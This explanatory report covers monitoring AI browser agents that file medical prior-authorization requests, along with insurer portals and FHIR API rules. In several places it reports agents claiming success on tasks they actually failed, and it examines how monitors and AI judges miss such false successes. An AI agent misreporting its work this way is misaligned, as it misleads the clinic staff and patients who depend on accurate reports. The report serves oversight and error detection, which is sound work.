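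Failure counts also give all failures the same weight. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, warn that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and can hide rare, severe failures. They planted errors in synthetic audit documents and ran an early-stage system on them 220 times. Their monitors couldn't tell the runs with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's parts masked the difference. Most of the researchers work for one company, Reins AI, and they tested only one system.

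### A change that leaves the chart flat

If nobody at the clinic read the insurer's bulletin, this chart would not show that the meaning of "Provider number" had changed. The portal would still accept every form and return a confirmation number, so the failure rate would stay near 4%. Trial runs and page comparisons would not detect the change either.

A refused claim may be the first sign that an agent is making errors. Hewett (2026), in *Medical billing automation*, puts the delay between a wrong submission and its refusal at four weeks. The figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and Hewett's company, Asteroid, sells agents for this work. An agent that sends an insurer 20 requests a day, all with the same error, would file 400 wrong requests in those four weeks (20 working days). *Measuring Agents in Production* describes the same problem at a company whose AI agents for insurance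 work get feedback only through financial losses or delayed approvals.

The clinic would discover the change through reconciliation once the refusals arrived. If it counts refusals by insurer and reason, it would easily notice the insurer going from refusing one of these 20 claims a day to refusing all 20 for the same reason. It would take longer to notice if it counted all insurers' refusals together. The clinic could find the change sooner by calling the insurer each month about one recent request and asking whether every field is correct.

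### The reconciliation table

Reconciliation matches every submission against independent evidence of what the receiving system did with it. For the MRI, the clinic could use these rules:

| Submission | Reply expected | Example deadline | If none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request on the portal | A confirmation number that a later search also finds | 1 hour | Search again, then follow the retry rule |
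| The same request | Approval, refusal or a question | 7 days, or sooner if the scan is urgent | Check the portal, then have staff call |
| Faxed notes | The notes appear with the request on the portal | 2 working days | Check the number and pages, resend once, then call |
| EDI claim file | A 999 accepting the file | 1 working day | Check whether other files have gone unanswered too |
| Claim for the scan | A 277CA with the insurer's claim number | 3 working days | Ask the clearinghouse, then the insurer |
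| The same claim | An 835 showing payment or refusal | 30 days | Send a status query, then have staff call |

These deadlines are only examples, and the clinic can set its own for each insurer from past reply times. If it chooses the time by which 99% of replies have arrived, replies to about one in 100 ordinary submissions will be late even though nothing has gone wrong. The clinic also has to leave enough time to correct and resend a claim before the insurer's filing deadline.

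The table should start from the doctors' orders, not the agent's log, because the log won't include requests the agent never started. The clinic should also check the portal for requests that match no order, which could be duplicates or requests for the wrong patient.

A person or an automated process has to work through the overdue rows. Hewett describes a group of agents that enrols people in health insurance and runs about 26,500 times a month. By the vendor's own figures, about 13% of these runs belong to a separate process that finds stuck cases and either finishes them or passes them to a person. Hewett also reports, again from the vendor's own figures, that individual agents have run more than 10,000 times without a false success. If the company checked every outcome, that would put the true rate of false successes below about 0.03%, but Hewett doesn't explain how it checked them.

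### Detecting failures from logs or with a second model

Reconciliation is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of failure in the run itself. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent based on qwen3.7-plus as it attempted 361 desktop tasks. The agent failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those. The monitor applies a CUSUM to signs of trouble within a run, such as unexpected screens and phrases like "going in circles". It caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. It caught only 22% of failures on browser tasks, because many of those it missed were quick and showed no sign of difficulty. A request completed smoothly but for the wrong knee would be a failure of this kind.

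*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested a simple classifier that looks for telltale words in the logs of simulated customer-service agents. By flagging 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. The best AI judge found 13% at the same flag rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. The classifier still did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the share of false successes. It ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real success about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the judge.

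AI judges do better in some other tests. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, then matched each recording with the other task's instruction, so that the run looked complete but did the wrong thing. On the harder recordings, GPT-5.5 rejected 90.0% of the wrong runs but also 28.2% of the correct ones. The judges had the most trouble identifying unrequested side effects, such as a message posted to the wrong channel.

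Inspecting the application itself, not just screenshots, may help detect failed runs. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a checker that does this and can decline to give a verdict. On a set of Android tasks, it wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that relied on a vision model. The checker reached a verdict on 82% of runs. A clinic can inspect its own patient-record system this way, but not the insurer's database.

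The table applies these error rates to a day with 200 tasks, of which ten fail unnoticed:

| Detector | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Alerts that day | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' monitor | 42.3% | 6.6% | 17 | 4 |
| Classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | About 5% | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge, tested by Lù and colleagues | 90.0% | 28.2% | 63 | 9 |
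| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, tested by Lù and colleagues | 75.4% | 23.3% | 52 | 8 |
| *VeriCUA* | 92.3% | 12.1% | 32 | 9 |

The rows don't show which detector is best, because each test used different tasks and Lù and colleagues selected difficult ones. With every detector, most alerts would be false, and the share of false alerts rises as the agent improves. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculate that if their detector flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts are real when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% when 1% fail. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs a person should review first. They also found run length to be an unreliable warning sign, since failed runs were longer than successful ones in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail tasks.

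The clinic can choose a detector's false-alarm rate in advance. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method for this, and Kumar and colleagues use a related one. The chosen rate holds only while ordinary runs resemble those used to set the detector's threshold. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate tripled. The clinic would therefore have to reset the threshold after each model update, and perhaps after a portal redesign.

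### Human review and tired reviewers

People still do much of the checking. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the 31 teams that answered the question used human verification. The interviewed teams that used an AI judge also had people review its work. Some sent low-confidence cases to experts, along with a random sample of high-confidence ones. The random sample can catch new kinds of error that an automated check may miss every time.

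Silna sends a set percentage of its agents' submissions to specialists, who correct mistakes and mark them as minor or major. It lowers the percentage as results for a portal accumulate. The percentage shouldn't reach zero, since the insurer can change the portal at any time.

Staff who review a small sample of tasks will find common problems sooner than rare ones. If 2% of tasks contain a hidden error and staff review ten tasks a day, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one error on a given day and a 64% chance over five days. A portal that receives eight of the 200 tasks would appear in the daily sample only about a third of the time, so the clinic should include at least one task from every portal.

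Reviewing whole runs is slow. In the study by Lù and colleagues, checking 850 recordings took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, ten reviews a day would take two and a half hours, and reviewing all 63 alerts from the GPT-5.5 judge would take almost 16 hours.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly everything they see is correct. No one seems to have measured this fatigue directly in people who review agents, but people miss errors even in short studies. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants missed quick actions while watching an agent work, and one didn't notice it putting four croissants in a shopping cart. When Rosset and colleagues showed human reviewers their AI judge's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

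The clinic could show reviewers the AI judge's verdict only after they have given their own. Reviewers could then use it to find errors they missed, without being encouraged to copy its answer. Showing the order and the submitted form side by side would also reduce searching.

To measure reviewers' attention, the clinic can plant known errors in the review queue, using copies that can't reach an insurer. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of real errors of similar difficulty. An observed error rate of 2% would then suggest a true rate of about 2.5%. Planted errors won't test whether reviewers know the insurer's latest rules unless the person planting them does.

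### Pausing one portal and repairing the damage

The clinic should decide in advance which findings stop the agent. Boston and colleagues adapt a four-level scale from safety engineering. The most serious failures halt automated processing, and those at the next level require human review before anyone relies on the result. Less serious failures get periodic sampling or an automatic response. A request filed for the wrong patient might immediately stop the agent's work in that portal, while a slow page might only go into a weekly report.

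For the "Provider number" error, the response could have four stages:

1. *Pause.* The harness stops new submissions to this insurer but keeps collecting replies. Work for other insurers continues, and staff take over urgent scans.
2. *Identify.* Staff list every request sent to this insurer since the rule changed, including those with no refusal yet. If they don't know the date, they can check requests from different weeks until they find the first wrong one.
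3. *Repair.* Staff correct a few requests and ask the insurer to confirm the result before anyone changes the other 400. The method depends on each request's status, since a pending request may need an amendment and a refused claim may need a correction or an appeal.
4. *Restart.* The agent does a trial run, then submits five requests that staff check individually. It next takes a fifth of the queue, and finally all of it.

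The second stage depends on good records. Steel's *Diagnose Browser-Agent Failures in Production*, a guide from a company that sells browser services for agents, recommends linking every log, screenshot and retry to one run identifier. Without that identifier, a retry can look like the original run. The clinic would also need to record the model and instruction version each run used.

The clinic can automate some pauses. After portals locked accounts because of repeated failed logins, Silna began counting consecutive login failures. When the count reaches a set limit, its system disables the credential and notifies staff.

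A staged restart needs a way to send only part of the work to the agent. In *AI-Powered Browser Automation for Insurance Portal Auth*, an engineer's account of similar work, riwsky describes managing releases with feature flags, switches that can turn a new version on for selected work. Five correct requests are enough to show that a fault affecting every request is gone, but they can't rule out a fault that affects only some. If 30% of requests still failed, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. For an error that only the insurer can detect, the clinic should also get the insurer's confirmation of the first few requests before sending the agent more work.

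Trying to clear the backlog quickly can get the agent's account locked. Hewett reports that portals may lock accounts with many simultaneous sessions, and that one operation allows about five per login. With five sessions, 60 accumulated requests that take 15 minutes each would take three hours to clear.

### The privacy cost of screenshots

The records that make repairs possible also contain patients' names, diagnoses and insurance numbers. At 50 screenshots per task, 200 tasks a day produce 10,000 images, or about 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. Prasad and Campbell report that their company records a video of every session and can replay a submission from three months earlier. Such an archive helps find errors, but a breach could expose far more patients than a leak of one day's work.

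Browserbase's *6 challenges healthcare orgs face when building browser agents*, a vendor's guide, advises companies to choose carefully what logs and recordings capture. Naagarajan and Streif note that monitoring real logs requires data-protection measures, including honoring people's rights to access and delete their data. Using a second model to check every screenshot may also send patient data to another company, in which case the clinic's contracts have to cover that company too.

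The clinic can limit what it records to what each check needs. It can compare pages with patient details masked, and count steps and repeats without any images. For reconciliation, it mainly needs the submitted values, the confirmation and a picture of the final form. It could delete most other screenshots after a few days and keep full recordings only for failed runs and the random sample.

If the clinic deletes everything early, it can't investigate errors that emerge after four weeks. It could keep the final form until the insurer has paid the claim and the time for corrections has passed, and limit access to the staff who investigate errors. The alerts should stay in the audit record. Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a detector to find failed runs and quietly remove them, so the clinic should record any deletion.

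## Replacing portals and fax with standard interfaces

Much of this testing and monitoring would be unnecessary if the clinic's agent could send the MRI request straight to the insurer's computer. US regulators are pushing insurers to offer APIs for this purpose, and browser developers are working on a way for ordinary websites to offer actions to agents. With an API, the agent would not have to look for buttons or dismiss pop-ups. It would still have to choose the right information to send, and only some insurers will have an API.

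### What a documented interface gives an agent

The new prior authorization APIs use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a web-based standard for health data. Three guides divide a request into steps:

1. *Coverage Requirements Discovery.* The clinic's software asks whether this patient's insurer requires approval for a knee MRI.
2. *Documentation Templates and Rules.* The insurer returns a questionnaire, and the software fills in what it can from the patient's record.
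3. *Prior Authorization Support.* The software sends the request and receives the insurer's response.

The second step addresses a common failure in HealthAdminBench, where agents learned too late what information a form required. An agent that receives the questionnaire at the start can collect this information before filling in the form.

Errors also become easier to handle. After a failed submission, a portal may show a blank page, but an API can return something like this simplified example:

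```
{
  "result": "rejected",
  "field": "physiotherapy.weeks",
  "problem": "required value missing"
}
```

The agent can determine which field to fix and that the insurer hasn't filed the request. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) applies the same idea to office software, using interfaces that have separate commands for reading a document's current state and return errors an agent can act on.

An insurer can redesign its portal without warning, but changes to the FHIR format come with notice. The latest versions of the three FHIR guides appeared in a federal rule on August 4, 2026 and took effect on October 1, according to *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* from the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry group that advises the US government.

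The contents can still change while the format stays the same. Block (2026) points out in *The policy behind the API must keep pace with coverage rules* that a prior authorization API works only if the insurer keeps its medical policy, code lists, clinical rules and questionnaires aligned. If the insurer starts requiring eight weeks of physiotherapy before a scan but forgets to update the questionnaire, the clinic's agent will answer every question correctly and the insurer will still refuse the scan.

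An API, like EDI, can accept a value that is valid but false. Separate fields for the ordering doctor and the imaging centre would make the "Provider number" mistake less likely, but an API would still accept an invented number of weeks of physiotherapy.

### Screens and programming interfaces compared

An API might seem certain to make an agent more successful, but experiments give mixed results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, set agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including word processors, audio editors and a web browser. One group of agents worked from screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The other used written commands from a library that covers each application. Both groups had the same goals and starting conditions, and the same programs checked the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

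| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2 |

All three models tested with both the screen and the command library did about twice as well with the screen, mainly because the library lacked many of the functions the tasks needed. By the researchers' count, it could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. When they added the missing functions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the checking programs to identify those functions, so 69.3% is an upper estimate of the score with a better library.

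Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 failures from the best agent of each kind. For the agent that used commands, 93.8% of the failures came from functions that were missing or didn't work as documented. For the agent that used the screen, 61.3% came from carrying out the steps wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation, and the rest came from failing to find a control.

Commands also left out the default names and settings that applications fill in on screen. An agent using commands had to work these out and sometimes got them wrong. If the insurer's portal preselects "outpatient" as the place of treatment, an agent that moves to the API may have to supply that value itself.

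The gap nearly disappears when both interfaces offer the same functions. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four kinds of task, such as finding a route through a 3D building or marking objects in a video. They gave the same Gemini Flash model either a screen or an API for the same operations. The scores differed by at most four points, and the model did better with the screen on two of the four kinds of task. These tasks are very different from filling in insurance forms, but the comparison isolates the effect of the interface better than most.

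Older models did worse with screens. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of 120 PowerPoint tasks, agents that used the screen did much worse than one that ran Claude Opus 4.5 with programming tools. In Artificial Analysis's tests, newer models have since scored 98% on web-based office tasks with screenshots alone. As models improve, the case for an API depends less on whether the agent can operate a page and more on speed, clear errors and protection from redesigns. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 took 456 seconds per task with the screen and 254 with commands, although it completed fewer tasks with commands.

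#### Giving the agent both

A clinic will probably need an agent that can use either route. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added callable functions to a set of desktop tasks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to describe functions to AI models. With these functions, most models completed more tasks in fewer steps.

However, agents often ignore functions they could use. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites the same benchmark as showing that even strong models called such functions on only 36.3% of tasks. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a study of one software task, just six of 21 runs used only the MCP functions the researchers attached. The clinic shouldn't leave this choice to the model. If an insurer has an API, the harness can send the request through it and block the portal's "Submit" button. Blocking the button also prevents the agent from filing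 the same request by both routes.

The wording of commands also affects how often an agent makes format errors. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with screen commands in OpenAI's style and in Anthropic's. With Anthropic's, the model made 48 format errors per 1,000 calls instead of 92, but its score rose by less than a point. Most of these errors evidently did little harm, perhaps because the software rejects badly formed commands and the agent can try again.

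Even with a complete interface, agents still have to do the hardest part of the work. The agents in *χ-Bench* never had to navigate a screen, but they failed most of their tasks, often because of poor judgement.

### Two federal rules and a proposal

Three federal measures affect the MRI example, each covering a different part of it:

| | Interoperability rule (2024) | Claims attachments rule (March 2026) | Proposed rule (April 2026) |
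|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Approval requests, except for drugs | Documents that support a claim | Drugs, and the standard format for approval requests |
| Format | FHIR | X12 275 and 277, with HL7 documents | FHIR in place of the X12 278 |
| Who must comply | Certain government-regulated insurers | Health plans, clearinghouses and providers that bill electronically | The same insurers for drugs, and the whole industry for the new format |
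| Deadline | January 1, 2027 | May 26, 2028 | None until the rule is final |

#### Approval requests

The interoperability rule requires insurers to offer an API for prior authorization. It covers Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people in Medicare), Medicaid, the children's programme CHIP, and plans sold on the federal insurance exchange. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that the rule excludes original Medicare, employers' plans and plans sold on state exchanges. If the MRI patient is insured through an employer, the rule doesn't require the insurer to offer the clinic an API. Clinics don't have to use the APIs either.

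Part of the rule already applies. According to CMS, since 2026 affected insurers have had to give a reason for every refusal, even if the request came by fax or portal. The rule also gives insurers seven days for ordinary decisions and 72 hours for urgent ones. The clinic can put these limits into its reconciliation table.

Voluntary pledges reach further than the rule. In June 2025, 58 insurers promised to standardise electronic requests using FHIR. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that Amazon, Google, Meta and two other employers agreed in October to reform prior authorization in the plans they fund themselves, which cover millions of people. A clinic can't rely on a pledge as it can on a legal deadline, so it would need to check each insurer.

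#### Documents for claims

The other final rule is *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS. Suppose the clinic has billed for the scan and the insurer wants to see the doctor's notes before it pays. Under the rule, the insurer requests the notes with an X12 277, and the clinic sends them with an X12 275. The notes follow guides from HL7, which also maintains FHIR.

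Congress first called for such a standard in 1996, and a later law set a 2014 deadline for adopting it. HHS proposed one in 2005 but dropped it after commenters argued that the technology wasn't mature. HHS now expects annual savings of $782 million and costs of $478 million, for a net saving of about $304 million.

The rule doesn't cover the notes that the clinic faxes with its *approval* request. HHS had proposed a standard for those too, but decided not to adopt one for now after commenters warned that it might not fit the existing 278 message or the FHIR requirements in the interoperability rule. After May 2028, the clinic could send the same notes electronically to support a claim and still have to fax them to get the scan approved.

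#### The proposed rule

CMS released the proposal on April 10, 2026. It would make FHIR the legal standard for prior authorization across the industry, replacing the 278 and, for this purpose, the 270/271 messages that check a patient's coverage. It would also require insurers to add drugs to their APIs by October 2027 and to report their APIs' addresses to CMS, which would publish them in one place.

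The comment period ended on June 15, and CMS appears not to have issued a final version by the end of November. The August rule, an annual rule on hospital payments, updated the FHIR guides to versions that CMS had put forward in this proposal, but it left the 278 in place as the legal standard.

### How ready insurers and clinics are

In summer 2025, 63% of the medical plans in CAQH's survey were still building their prior authorization APIs. Among providers that reported some progress, about 20% were building theirs. More than 100 other providers had not begun or didn't know.

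The sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with 16 plans and 76 providers, which would mean that ten plans and 16 providers were at the building stage. Including the other 100 or more providers lowers the providers' share from about 20% to 9% or less. Even if CAQH had chosen the plans at random, ten out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

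WEDI's surveys are more recent. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reports the November results, six weeks before the deadline:

- One in ten insurers was completely ready, nearly two-thirds were at least halfway, and 17% had not started.
- 62% of insurers had found the work more expensive than expected, and none had found it cheaper.
- Fewer than a tenth of providers had finished, a fifth had not started, and 7% had no plans to.

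In February, 10% of insurers hadn't started, down from 42% a year earlier, according to Becker's *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs*. The rise to 17% since then could easily be due to a different group of respondents, since the February survey had only about 45 insurers and insurers are unlikely to have undone their work.

Landi (2026) reports in *ONC, CMS move electronic prior authorization into real-world testing* that federal agencies have opened voluntary tests in which insurers, clinics and software companies can try out their connections. A clinic could use these tests to check its agent against an insurer's API without creating a real request.

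Health plans also expect faster adoption of FHIR than providers do. In CAQH's survey, plans that gave an estimate expected to handle 60% of their prior authorizations through FHIR in 2027 and 72% in 2028, while providers expected 33% and 41%. If the providers are right, most requests will still go by other routes in 2028.

Moving only some requests to a standard interface saves the clinic less than one would expect from the percentages. The clinic still has to run the morning trial on each remaining portal, whether it sends that portal two requests a day or eight. At two a day, new failures also take about four times as long to show up in the daily counts as they do at eight.

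### Replacing the 278 or building on it

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, wants FHIR to replace the 278. In its June 2026 comments on the proposal, it argues that a rule for the whole industry would reduce hospitals' current patchwork of portals, phone calls and faxes. It asks that providers be allowed to use either method until the end of 2028, with FHIR compulsory from January 1, 2029. It would keep the 270/271 coverage check until a FHIR version has proved reliable at scale.

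X12's chief executive published its objection to giving up a message that already works. Some of the country's clearinghouses alone process more than 83 million prior authorization messages a year. X12 expects a second format would force many organisations to support both, doubling their translation and testing. It also argues that a new format won't help a clinic find out whether a scan needs approval or which documents to send if the insurer's rules are unclear.

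Both organisations have a stake in the outcome. X12 sells licences for its guides, and hospitals would save labour largely at the insurers' expense.

The volume of 278 transactions shows that the standard works, but its use has grown slowly. X12 cites CAQH estimates that fully electronic authorizations rose from 95 million to 102 million in a year, while 170 million still went through portals or manual channels. At that rate, moving those 170 million to the 278 would take about 24 years.

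The underlying disagreement is about why so many requests are sent without the 278. X12's view is that its format isn't the obstacle, which is supported by the fact that 98% of claims use it. But claims usually go through without extra documents, while approvals often depend on evidence that each insurer specifies differently. The FHIR questionnaires are meant to handle those differences, so FHIR could help even if the X12 format isn't at fault, though nobody has yet shown that it does so at national scale.

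The AHA agrees with X12 that a format isn't enough. It warns that an insurer could follow every FHIR guide and still apply overly complex or clinically inappropriate criteria. Some insurers might use the questionnaires while others keep asking for attachments, and clinics would have to support both. Insurers and software companies might also run different versions of the guides at the same time. Block similarly argues in *From API Connectivity to Workflow* (2026) that an API can pass every conformance test and still leave care teams worse off.

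Clinics may also still need X12 after they adopt FHIR. According to the AHA, the FHIR guide for submitting requests wraps the X12 278 transaction and still relies on its data elements. The AHA wants HHS to make the new standard usable without X12's proprietary materials.

It also notes that the proposal doesn't explain what a clinic should do when an electronic request fails. The obvious fallback is the portal, so a clinic with a working API would still want an agent or staff member who can use the portal.

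### Websites that offer actions to agents

A less ambitious approach keeps the website and adds a list of actions for agents. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers, describes a proposal for this, WebMCP, in which a website declares what its controls do so that an agent doesn't have to guess. The insurer's portal might offer an action called "submit prior authorization", with named fields for the patient, the billing code and the notes. The agent would fill in the fields and call the action from the open page.

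This would protect the agent from moved buttons and renamed labels, as long as the insurer updated the action whenever it changed the form. Otherwise, the agent could call an action that no longer matched the page. A similar error occurred in Zecchini's tests, where an agent clicked "Cancel" because of a wrong hidden label.

WebMCP is still experimental. Google opened a public trial with Chrome 149 in June 2026. The developers' notice *Intent to Experiment* schedules the trial to end with version 156 and estimates general release in version 157. Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) lists companies that are trying it, including Expedia, Booking.com, Shopify, Etsy, Instacart and Target. Most are shops and travel sites, so an agent that orders gloves may benefit sooner than one that requests scans.

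WebMCP is also not an official web standard. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* explains that the specification is a community group draft at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, and is not on track to become one. W3C's *webmachinelearning minutes* from August 2026 recorded that its technical reviewers had not yet responded, and the review was marked as lacking support from multiple stakeholders.

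The current version of WebMCP also needs an open browser tab and doesn't work in "headless" browsers, which run without a visible window. Companies often run agents this way on servers, so a clinic might have to change its setup to use it.

Functions written for agents are already common elsewhere. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked about 177,000 public MCP tools up to early 2026. But anyone can publish such a tool, and a third party's tool for an insurer's portal may still click through the same pages. Before relying on it, the clinic should find out who maintains it and whether it connects to an interface the insurer supports.
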